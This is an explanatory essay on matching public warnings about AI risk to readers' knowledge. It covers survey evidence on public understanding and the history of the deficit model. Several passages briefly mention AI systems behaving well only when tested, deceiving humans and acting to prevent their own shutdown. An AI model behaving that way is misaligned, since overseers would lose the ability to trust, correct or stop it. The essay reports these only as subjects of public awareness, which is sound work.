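# Matching public communication about AI risk to different levels of knowledge

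## What it means to match a warning about AI to what people know

AI risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. These range from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. AI companies, governments, researchers, journalists and campaign groups take part, as do ordinary people when they ask questions, object or pass on a warning. The definition is adapted from a general one in *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication for the US National Research Council. The committee distinguished risk messages, which are single statements such as a leaflet or a press release, from the longer process of exchange around them.

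Readers of a risk message about AI vary widely in what they already know. A retired teacher who has never used a chatbot and an engineer who trains language models may read the same web page. The committee described the dilemma this creates in communicating risks of any kind. A message precise enough to satisfy specialists is often too complex for anyone else, but one that non-experts can follow has to leave things out, and critics can then attack it as incomplete or manipulative.

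One response is to give everyone the same message, written for one assumed level of knowledge. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), which presents an interactive display of what can go wrong with uses of AI such as facial recognition, aims at remedies that people can understand whatever their technical background. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, reduces the whole concern to two sentences for use with anybody: many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and there is a good chance that people will not be able to control them.

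A tailored message is a version written for a particular group or person. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues for tailoring in safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is safe enough. Technical reviewers, regulators and the public may each need the same findings in a different form. In health research, *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* uses "targeted" for messages to a subgroup and "tailored" only for messages to one individual. The difference affects cost, since five groups need five leaflets, while a version for each person needs software that uses information about that person. Both approaches assume that different readers do better with different texts, so "tailored" can cover both.

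Tailoring in this wide sense includes much that is unrelated to knowledge. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) lists three strategies: personalisation, feedback and content matching. Printing the reader's name on a leaflet, a form of personalisation, may attract attention, but it does not make the leaflet easier to follow.

The remaining option is a layered message, a single publication with a short, plain account first and more technical detail after it. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compares a full impact report on an AI system to the dense information on the back of a food packet, which many shoppers find too complex. A short label can go in front of the report. Readers choose how much detail to read, so nobody has to work out in advance what each reader knows.

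### Technical level, risk, framing and messenger

A communicator can change four things about a warning that an AI system may behave well while its makers test it and badly afterwards.

A warning's technical level depends on its vocabulary, the background knowledge it requires and how much of the mechanism it explains. A plain warning about an AI system that behaves well only when it is watched might compare the system to a driver who slows down only for speed cameras. A technical version would describe how researchers detect the behaviour and how often it occurs. *Meta Alignment Communication Guide*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, advises writers to define any unavoidable technical term immediately in simple words, without using more technical terms in the definition.

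The communicator can also talk about a different risk, such as the risk to jobs or children's safety. Framing presents the same fact differently. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example that a 10% chance that something will happen sounds more likely than a 90% chance that it will not, though the two are the same. Finally, the communicator can choose a different messenger, since people may react differently to the same sentence from a company's chief executive than from a family doctor.

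Much of the advice to "know your audience" concerns the choice of risk, the framing and the messenger, and hardly touches what the audience knows. *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide from the campaign group ControlAI, recommends beginning with what the listener already cares about, comparing AI with bridges, aircraft and nuclear power, and quoting company heads and prize-winning scientists. It includes one line on learning the listener's "current knowledge and concerns". The Center for AI Safety also suggests starting from shared values, and using a worry about unemployment to start a conversation about losing control of AI.

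On technical level, both groups give much the same advice for every listener, which is to use everyday words. They favour tailoring messages by values and topic but keeping the difficulty nearly uniform. Such guides therefore don't support writing separate versions for people who know more and people who know less. Broader advice doesn't settle the question either. SESYNC's *How To Reach Your Audience*, from a US environmental research centre, advises that each audience may require a different message, but a communicator could follow that advice by changing any of the four.

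In practice, changing one of the four often changes another. A writer who simplifies a text about AI will often switch to a different risk, because a fake video of a politician takes one sentence to explain and the loss of human control takes several. Having a scientist present the warning tends to make it more technical. An experiment that changes two of these at once can show that one version worked better than another, but not that the difficulty of the text was the reason.

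### Judgment, concern and action

The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) distinguished five overlapping goals of science communication, from sharing the excitement of research to influencing behaviour and policy preferences, and said that the best approach depends on the goal. For warnings about AI, the most important goals are informed judgment, concern and political action.

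The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication put the aim of informed judgment first. By its account, communication succeeds when people understand the issue better and are satisfied that they are adequately informed within the limits of what is known. They need not agree with the communicator or with each other. An accurate article about AI may therefore succeed even if it leaves a reader less frightened than before.

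A communicator who wants readers to be concerned would count the same reader as a failure, because success here depends on how serious the reader thinks the risk is. That judgment can change whether or not the reader could explain the risk to a neighbour.

Several organisations go further and say openly that their purpose is political action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in its 2024 communications strategy that it aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they look for the themes most likely to bring that about.

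People can understand the risks of AI without acting on them. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people at AI companies already know the arguments about risk but fail to act on them because of competition and commercial incentives. If that is right, a better explanation would not change what they do. Other people may worry a great deal and have no idea what to do about it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) draws on a distinction from health research between threat (how bad the danger looks) and efficacy (whether a person believes there is a useful response). Telling people about a risk conveys only the threat. A message meant to produce action also needs to name an action, which may be all that a well-informed reader lacks.

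The committee found it hard to decide how far public officials in a democracy can legitimately go beyond informing people and try to influence them. A campaign group faces no such limit, so a ministry and a campaign group could reasonably write different messages even if they had the same evidence about what persuades different audiences.

### When tailoring pays

Suppose the aim is fixed and measurable, and the audience is divided into groups. Let p(g) be the share of people in group g, and let R(m,g) be the average response of group g to message m, in units that suit the aim, such as correct answers on a quiz, points on a scale of worry, or letters to a representative.

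A communicator limited to one message should choose the one with the highest average over everybody:

**Best uniform result** = the largest value, over all messages m, of Σ p(g) R(m,g)

A communicator who can send each group its own message gets:

**Best tailored result** = Σ p(g) × (the largest R(m,g) for that group)

The gain from tailoring is the result with tailored messages minus the result with one message for everyone. It can't fall below zero, because the person who tailors can always choose to send everyone the same message. Tailoring helps only if there is a crossover, where one message works best for one group and another works best for a different group. If the same message is best for every group, the gain is zero, even if the groups respond by very different amounts.

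Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, work out the theory for marketing. They illustrate it with a hypothetical company that texts customers either "sale ends today" or a warning that few items are left. In one scenario, average spending is 24.5 with the sale text and 26.5 with the low-stock text, and sending each customer the text that works better for them raises it to 26.9. In another, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and choosing customer by customer adds nothing. Customers' income affects their response to each text in exactly the same way in both scenarios, but in the second, the low-stock text has such a large overall advantage that it leads to more spending at practically every income.

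The following numbers for a warning about AI are also invented. Novices make up 60% of the audience and informed readers 40%. The other numbers are points gained on whatever scale the communicator cares about.

| | Share of audience | Plain message | Technical message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 10 | 3 |
| Informed readers | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| Average over everyone | | 6.8 | 4.2 |

If everyone gets the same message, the plain one scores best, at 6.8 points. Sending novices the plain version and informed readers the technical one raises the score to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. The 1.6-point gain comes entirely from the informed readers, who are 40% of the audience and do 4 points better with the technical version.

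If the technical message moved informed readers by 1 point instead of 6, with the other figures unchanged, novices would still respond to the plain message five times as strongly as informed readers do. A survey would show a large difference between the groups, but tailoring would gain nothing, because the plain message would now work best for both. Justifying a second version of a warning therefore takes evidence that it works better than the first among the people who would get it, not just evidence that people who know more about AI react differently.

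The gain from tailoring also depends on group size. If informed readers were 5% of the audience and the responses stayed as in the original example, tailoring would add only 0.2 points. Shchetkina and Berman also point to the correlation between one person's responses to different messages. Tailoring adds little when the people who respond strongly to one text also respond strongly to the other. With AI, for example, someone who follows the subject may read any warning closely, while someone who finds it dull may skim them all.

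The arithmetic leaves out the cost of writing, checking and testing a second version, which should be subtracted from the gain. It also counts a point equally no matter who gains it, which suits a campaign that wants the largest total effect but perhaps not a public body with a duty to inform everyone. If each message is judged by its score in the group it serves worst, the plain message scores 2 and the technical message 3, so the technical message would replace the plain one as the better single message for everyone.

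### Warnings that reach the wrong readers

The figure of 8.4 holds only if every reader gets the right version. If a fraction e of each group gets the wrong one, novices average 10 − 7e, informed readers average 6 − 4e, and the whole audience averages 8.4 − 5.8e. Once e passes about 28%, tailoring does worse than sending everyone the plain message. If informed readers make up 5% of the audience, an error rate of 3% is enough to eliminate the gain.

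Sending a novice the technical text does more harm than sending an informed reader the plain one. The uniform plan sends everyone the plain text, so mistakes that affect only informed readers can't make tailoring worse than that plan. If mistakes affected only novices, tailoring would stay ahead until 38% of them received the technical text. With numbers like these, a communicator who is unsure about a reader should send the plain version.

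The formula depends on each group seeing only its own message, but public warnings also reach people outside their intended audience. The US government unintentionally demonstrated this in 2026, after AI companies told it of newly discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. On 2 December, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), three government bodies jointly announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged those who run the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption.

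The two notices are compatible. Replacing the encryption in a large network is slow, so its owner can have good reason to start at once even if nobody is about to attack. But everyone could read both notices, and the summary of Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) presented them as a disagreement between the government and its own agency. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. Rumours about AI and encryption were already circulating, so the notices were probably not the only source of confusion. Still, when both groups see both versions, they respond to the pair, and that response may be worse than the response to either version alone.

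Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, the other company behind the findings. This was closer to a layered message. It had five paragraphs for all readers, with an assurance in the first that there was no immediate threat to the public, and links to the government notices and technical papers for those who wanted more. But that first paragraph also mentions "NIST's post-quantum standards" without explaining that these are US government standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A layered message avoids the sorting problem only if the top layer is plain and readers who need the detail find it.

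Whether AI warnings should come in separate versions depends on facts we cannot get from the arithmetic. How unevenly do people understand AI and its risks, and how large is each group as a result? Does lack of knowledge explain public attitudes to technology, as the deficit model holds, or do attitudes rest mostly on other things? Do people who know more about AI worry about it more, or less? Does prior knowledge change what an explanation conveys, so that a text that helps a novice can hinder an expert? Have experiments with AI risk messages found that different audiences respond best to different versions, or only that the same version affects some audiences more strongly? Can anyone sort the public into groups and reach each one accurately enough? Could a single layered publication achieve most of the benefit without sorting anyone?

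## How unevenly people understand AI and its risks

The worked example used an assumed audience of 60% novices and 40% informed readers. The real shares depend on how researchers measure understanding, which they commonly do in four ways. They can ask people how much they have heard about AI (exposure), ask them to rate their own knowledge (subjective knowledge), or set questions with right and wrong answers (objective knowledge). They can also ask an open question and see whether people mention AI without being prompted.

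These measures can give different results for the same person. Someone who hears about AI on the news every evening may still believe that a chatbot works from a script. A programmer may call her knowledge "basic" because she compares herself with her colleagues. Someone may agree that AI could wipe out humanity when a pollster suggests it, but never have thought of it unaided. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that awareness was rising but uneven. It also found too few good surveys that repeat the same questions over the years, and too little use of validated measures, which are questions that researchers have checked against what they are supposed to measure.

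### Hearing about AI and using it

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted that February, found that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, but this can't explain the rise, because 47% had already answered "a lot" in 2025.

This measures only people's exposure to the subject. Pew obscures this by writing that 96% of adults "say they know at least a little about AI", when the question was about what they had heard or read.

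About half of US adults (51%) don't use chatbots. The full *Americans and AI 2026* report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Some non-users must still encounter AI, since 60% of all adults read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them.

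The word "AI" also means different things to different people. When Pew asked which technology came to mind first, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. No other kind of answer got more than 4%. If a warning opens with "AI" without specifying the kind of system, many readers will therefore picture the wrong kind.

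### What people say they know

People's ratings of their own knowledge about AI are a poor guide to their scores on a test. The best evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In late September and early October 2025, the firm asked people to rate their knowledge of AI technology and to say, for each of 16 abilities, whether AI already had it, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. It then grouped people by how many they got right.

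| Number right out of 16 | Share of adults | Claim a "basic understanding" | Claim a "working knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 (high) | 24% | 45% | 35% |
| 8–11 (moderate) | 61% | 42% | 31% |
| 0–7 (low) | 15% | 35% | 24% |

High scorers were only slightly more likely to claim a working knowledge. Multiplying each group's size by the share who made that claim shows that, of everyone who made it, about 27% were high scorers, 61% moderate and 12% low. These proportions are nearly the same as in the whole population, so a communicator can infer very little about a reader's score from such a claim.

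Claimed knowledge and actual scores showed opposite patterns by age. Adults under 55 were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge, but 47% of high scorers were 55 or older, and 36% of low scorers were under 35.

The test has weaknesses. To get full marks, a respondent had to deny that AI can feel genuine emotions, which is a disputed question in philosophy, and deny that it can run a successful company, which it may one day be able to do. Some low scorers may have overestimated AI rather than known nothing about it. Still, people were least aware of the abilities that matter most to a warning about losing control of AI. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, but just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

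People's ratings of their own understanding of AI also don't keep pace with their exposure to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes polling by Ipsos in about 30 countries, where over half of respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is. That share changed little between 2022 and 2025, while in a separate survey the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 47%. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different populations. People may judge their understanding against a technology that keeps changing, and so never feel they are catching up.

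### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research gave a short quiz to 2,301 US adults. They published the full dataset, which the education scholar Punya Mishra analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But only 39% chose the best answer to how chatbots learn to write, which is that they read huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

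Another question was about what happens when someone asks a chatbot something:

| What the chatbot is doing | All adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

Mishra counts word prediction as correct. With four options, random guessing would give 25%, so the share of people who knew the answer may be well below 28%. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. Using a chatbot seems to teach people little about how it works.

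The quiz's correct answer, word prediction, is only partly adequate for current chatbots. It accurately describes how they produce text. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

"Guessing" is misleading about the rest. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it to give answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. The words it favours are then no longer simply those most likely to come next in ordinary writing. The phrase also wrongly suggests that producing one word at a time rules out anything complicated. A novelist writes one word at a time too, however much thought went into the plot.

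The database answer has become less wrong, because many chatbots can now search the web before they reply and link to what they found. Searching for information is among the most common uses of chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so looking things up is probably what people mostly see AI do. Someone who has watched a chatbot list its sources has a decent reason to choose "looking up". The mistake is in the word "exact", because the model still composes new text from what it finds, and that text can be wrong. The people who thought that humans had typed in the answers were also partly right. Companies do pay people to write and grade example answers, although these make up a small part of what a model learns from.

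So the headline that 72% got the question wrong somewhat exaggerates how confused people are. The third of adults who think programmers wrote the rules matter more to anyone writing about AI risk. Their answer is plainly wrong about language models, whether or not the chatbot can search the web. It also makes dangerous behaviour sound like an ordinary bug that a programmer could find and delete.

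### Made-up answers

AI systems sometimes state false things fluently and confidently, which specialists call hallucination. In the Searchlight quiz, only 51% picked the right meaning of the term, and Mishra concluded that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

A second survey suggests that many of these people knew the fact but not the word for it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison report *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They described the problem in everyday language and asked people whether they agreed or disagreed.

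| Statement | Correct response | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong | Agree | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| An AI connected to the internet will never make things up | Disagree | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | Agree | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | Disagree | 51% | 18% | 31% |
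| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 15% | 36% |

Only 40% of the same people agreed that they knew what others mean by AI "hallucinating." Searchlight's question therefore seems to have mostly tested vocabulary. Among its respondents, 21% took the word literally and thought that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Many readers who would misunderstand "hallucinates" will understand "makes things up."

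Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, which could inflate some of these scores. But 68% correctly rejected the claim about the internet, so this tendency can't be the main explanation for the scores. The main explanation may be experience, since 53% said they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real.

People know that AI makes errors, but many don't know whether a careful user can prevent them. About half did not reject the idea that a good enough prompt guarantees a true answer, and most of that half chose the middle option.

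Eom and colleagues also asked respondents whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of the respondents, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed and a quarter chose neither. Before the questions, they had read a description of AI saying that some AI technologies can work without human supervision, so at least some of those who agreed had already come across that idea.

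The statement is ambiguous, though. Someone might agree with it because a chatbot normally acts only when somebody types something, or because they think a machine has no wishes of its own. Neither belief implies that the system will do only what its user intended. In the same survey, just 22% agreed that these systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, so many of the people who think AI does as it is told can't have much faith in its judgment. The 41.5% is best read as the share of people who might find the idea of an AI acting against instructions strange, not the share who believe AI is safe.

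### Faults that users see and faults they don't

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is only part of understanding what can go wrong with AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems. The Carnegie Mellon University team wrote two scenarios for each of 12 types of failure, all involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Many of the scenarios came from real incidents. In one, a bored user asks for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso gives an address along with a real person's name, email and phone number.

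In one study, each of 960 US participants was assigned one of 24 scenarios. Half saw only the setting, such as a user looking for something to do, and said what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was in real life. This design separates the problems people can think of themselves from those they find believable once described.

When people had to think of a problem themselves, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described made-up information. They rarely mentioned the improper collection and use of data, or companies' failure to be open about what their systems can and can't do. Both happen while a company is building or releasing a system, out of users' sight. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data problems more often than users did, and one said it was "built on the theft of intellectual properties". So someone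 can be good at using chatbots and still know little about how companies make them.

Participants seldom raised malicious uses of AI themselves, although these are common in published incidents. But those who read about problems caused by users tended to rate them as more likely than other kinds of problems. Everyone who saw a scenario about students having Waso write their essays thought it very likely. People seem to readily believe that others will abuse AI once they are reminded of the possibility.

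The setting also changed which harms people thought of. Li and colleagues used a failure of common sense in two scenarios. In one, Waso says that no African country begins with K, and in the other, it includes a cereal containing nuts in a recipe for someone with an allergy. Participants associated the first with wasted time and false beliefs, and the second with bodily injury. By giving people a concrete situation to think about, Li and colleagues got a much wider range of AI risks than earlier studies, which had suggested that people know of only a narrow set.

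The sample was far from typical. Li and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with an advertisement that mentioned generative AI, so 93% of participants used it, and most of these users considered themselves proficient. Most scenarios also asked participants to imagine being the user, which may have made them less likely to think of users as a source of harm. The exact percentages probably don't apply to the general public. But the public seems unlikely to be better than these participants at spotting faults in how companies design systems, except perhaps in data collection, which some non-users object to.

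### Human extinction as an unprompted answer

Existential risk is even further from everyday experience. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) has the longest run of figures on whether people think of it unprompted. The Observatory, a nonprofit, asks roughly 300 US adults on Prolific to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but doesn't count "technology".

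| Date | Named AI among their three |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It has more confidence in the upward trend, which it tentatively links to faster progress in AI and to news coverage in 2026 of AI systems going rogue.

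Even with a random sample of 300, chance alone could move the result by about five points either way. The increase from 12% to 15% could therefore be noise, while the later rise from 24% to 34% is probably too large to be noise. But these people weren't a random sample. Prolific's participants, as Li and colleagues point out, tend to know more about technology than the public does, so the title's claim about "the US public" goes beyond the data.

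The question also measures less than the word "aware" suggests. People can give only three answers, so someone who has read a book on AI and extinction but worries more about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change counts as unaware. The question also counts a person as aware if they write "robots" after watching a film, even if they couldn't say how AI might cause extinction.

People express much more concern about AI when a survey raises its risks first. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people read a description of superhuman AI and then a list of its possible risks, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it. Two months later, only 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted. The surveys asked different questions of different people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people accept that AI could threaten humanity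 when someone else raises it, even though it isn't among the first dangers they think of. People writing for the public therefore can't assume that readers already have the subject in mind.

### Differences by age, education and country

In the United States, exposure to chatbots varies greatly with age, and also with income. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. In the older group, 30% had heard nothing about them, and only 23% used one. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

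Young people's greater exposure to AI doesn't reliably make them better informed. They did best on Searchlight's question about how AI learns to write, while older people tended to pick the answer about rules written by programmers. But on Bryson Gillette's list of abilities, the high scorers were disproportionately old. This may be because familiarity with AI helps on the first test, while on the second people also lose points for thinking AI can do more than it can.

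Education is more consistently linked to knowledge of AI. College graduates did better on Searchlight's questions about how AI learns and what hallucination means. They also made up 53% of Bryson Gillette's high scorers but 22% of the low scorers. Nearly half of the high scorers had no degree, though, so a writer who took a degree as a sign of knowledge would misjudge many people.

Awareness of AI also differs widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34% had heard a lot, 47% a little and 14% nothing. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. People in richer countries had generally heard more, but wealth doesn't explain all the variation, since 52% had heard a lot in France and only 30% in Spain.

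Awareness of AI also varies widely within countries. In Japan, 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over. In Hungary, the figures were 49% for men and 27% for women. In Poland, 68% of adults who were online almost constantly had heard a lot, compared with 26% of those who went online less. In most of the countries, people with more education had heard more about AI.

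Surveys can miss the people who know least about AI, as two results from India show. Stanford HAI reports a University of Melbourne study in which more than 80% of employees in India said they regularly used AI at work. But in Pew's survey, India and Kenya were the only countries where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Both results can be true because the Melbourne researchers surveyed employees online, and Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. An organisation that relied on such a survey to plan a warning for the whole country could end up writing for a small minority.

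The international surveys are also limited because they mostly measure exposure and self-rated understanding. The factual tests described here are all American, so we don't know whether people in Japan, where exposure is highest, would do better than Americans on the Searchlight quiz.

### How much a warning can assume

A writer addressing American adults can safely assume that they have heard of AI and know that chatbots answer questions in writing. It's also fairly safe to assume they know a confident answer can be wrong, though perhaps a quarter don't. A warning about AI should explain almost everything else, because most Americans can't be relied on to know that a language model learned from text instead of following rules programmers wrote, that AI systems can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, or what specialists mean by "hallucination". In Kenya or India, a warning for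 the general public may need to begin by explaining what AI is.

The share of US adults who count as informed about AI depends on the measure. About 48% have heard a lot about AI, 39% know how models learn to write, and 24% are among Bryson Gillette's high scorers. All three measures require less knowledge than a technical warning does. A reader who meets all three could still be unable to follow an explanation of how researchers check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bryson Gillette also found that few adults would call their own knowledge advanced or expert, and some of those who do probably overestimate it.

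For a truly technical version, the informed share of the audience is therefore likely to be closer to the 5% in one earlier example than to the 40% in the other. A second version only slightly more technical than the plain one could suit many more people. But the writer couldn't identify them by asking who uses chatbots or who feels knowledgeable, because neither is a good indicator of what a person knows.

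## Whether lack of knowledge explains public attitudes to technology

Most adults know little about how a chatbot works. According to the deficit model, explaining it to them would change how they feel about AI. Scientists have long made the same assumption about nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food, and researchers have tested it on those subjects for much longer than on AI.

According to the deficit model, people doubt a technology mainly because they don't understand it, and teaching them about it will reduce their doubt. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who has distrusted nuclear power for thirty years because of a misunderstanding may still distrust it after someone corrects the misunderstanding. Teaching could also reduce doubt a little even if most of the doubt has other causes.

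In its original form, the model predicts that people who know more about a technology will be more supportive of it. Those who warn about AI often hope for the reverse, that people who understood AI better would worry more. In both cases, the communicator assumes that an informed public would agree with them.

### From school science to a theory of attitudes

This history usually starts with *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The Society argued that hostility or indifference to science weakened industry, and that citizens needed to know more science to judge public questions and make decisions about their own health. Some of its reasoning fits the deficit model. It blamed the public's demand for absolutely safe medicines and nuclear plants largely on a mistaken belief that science could make them so.

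But the Society was more careful than its later reputation suggests. It said that wider understanding would not automatically produce agreement, but was still worth pursuing because informed decisions tend to be better. It also admitted that hardly anyone had measured what adults understood, and called for research on whether people use that understanding when they form their views.

A 1982 US survey provides only weak evidence that knowledge makes people view science more favorably. In the survey, 90% of the most "attentive" fifth of the public thought that the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared with 66% of the least attentive three-fifths. But the survey counted people as attentive partly because they were interested in science, so people who already liked science were more likely to be in the attentive group, whether or not knowledge had affected their views.

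John Durant and his colleagues in Britain improved the measurement of public knowledge with a quiz they developed with the American political scientist Jon Miller. Durant, Evans and Thomas published British and American results in *Nature* in 1989. People heard statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made" and answered true, false or don't know. Many later surveys reused the questions, which let researchers compare scores with attitudes across countries and years.

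Jon Miller also wanted to determine who was scientifically literate. His definition had four parts, according to *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Steve Miller, 2007): knowing textbook facts, understanding scientific methods, appreciating the benefits of science, and rejecting superstitions such as astrology. The minimum level required to count as literate changed from one survey to the next, so a rise or fall in literacy could result from the changed threshold alone.

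The third part of the definition causes a deeper problem. If appreciating science is part of being literate, nobody can be both literate and hostile to science, so the definition guarantees a link between literacy and approval before anyone collects data. Bauer and colleagues point out that whether knowledgeable people approve of science is a question for research to answer. A test of "AI literacy" that gives marks for being suitably worried, or suitably enthusiastic, would have the same problem.

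### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known challenge to the deficit model came from interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne describes how the farmers dealt with the scientists who advised them afterwards.

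At first, scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. Then on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and said the ban would last three weeks. After three weeks, it extended the ban indefinitely.

The three-week forecast had some basis. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains that lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. A lamb at that level would have dropped below the limit in about a week if it had eaten no more caesium.

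But the lambs did eat more caesium, because it stays mobile in the hills' acid, peaty soil and the new grass absorbed it. The scientists had expected the soil to bind the caesium and the grass to be clean, as happens in lowland clay. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years after they began.

The farmers knew things that the scientists needed to know. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on hillside plots to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep into each plot. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

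Wynne attributes the loss of trust to the scientists' behavior as well as their mistake. They gave unqualified reassurances, turned out to be wrong, and didn't admit it. Farmers who followed their advice to hold on to their lambs ran short of grass and could lose their compensation.

The farmers also remembered Sellafield, the nuclear complex close to their land, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had covered up much of what happened. Some suspected the caesium came from there. Nobody had measured radioactivity in the nearby hills before Chernobyl, so officials had no earlier readings to show them.

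Wynne concludes that people always judge scientific information together with the institution that provides it, using what they know of that institution's record. Teaching the farmers more of the official science of 1986 wouldn't have helped, because its theory about their soil was wrong.

Trust did recover where scientists acted differently. Nisbet reports that farmers came to respect a local research institute whose staff spoke plainly and were open about what they didn't know, though the farmers still distrusted central government. *The science of the lambs* quotes a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future".

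The case is a limited guide to the general public. The farmers did lack knowledge of radioactivity, and a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* found it "hardly surprising" that local people in such studies struggled with the science and distrusted experts. But the farmers were also specialists. Collins and Evans re-examine the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as part of a theory that separates expertise from political rights. Their theory sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less.

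For AI, the closest equivalent to a hill farmer may be a nurse whose hospital has installed a diagnostic system, because she can see failures that its designers can't. Most people have no comparable experience of humans losing control of AI, but they do have experience of companies and governments, which they can use to judge the people telling them about the risk.

### The turn to dialogue

Critics such as Wynne changed the stated aims of British institutions. In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the deficit model for treating the public as passive recipients of expert knowledge, and recommended dialogue. In a 2026 follow-up to its original report, the Royal Society describes this as a pivotal moment.

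An institution that uses public dialogue to win people over still believes in the deficit model. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on GM crops called GM Nation. The debate showed that the public was far from convinced of the benefits, which wasn't what the government had hoped to hear. According to Bauer and colleagues, some people then blamed the process for giving environmental groups too much influence, and others decided that more dialogue was needed until the public had the "right" attitude.

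In a 2025 UK survey cited by the Royal Society, people wanted more dialogue about science, but they also wanted more information, with three-fifths feeling they heard too little. Trust in scientists depended on who employed them, as Wynne would expect. While 87% trusted scientists at universities, fewer trusted those in industry or government.

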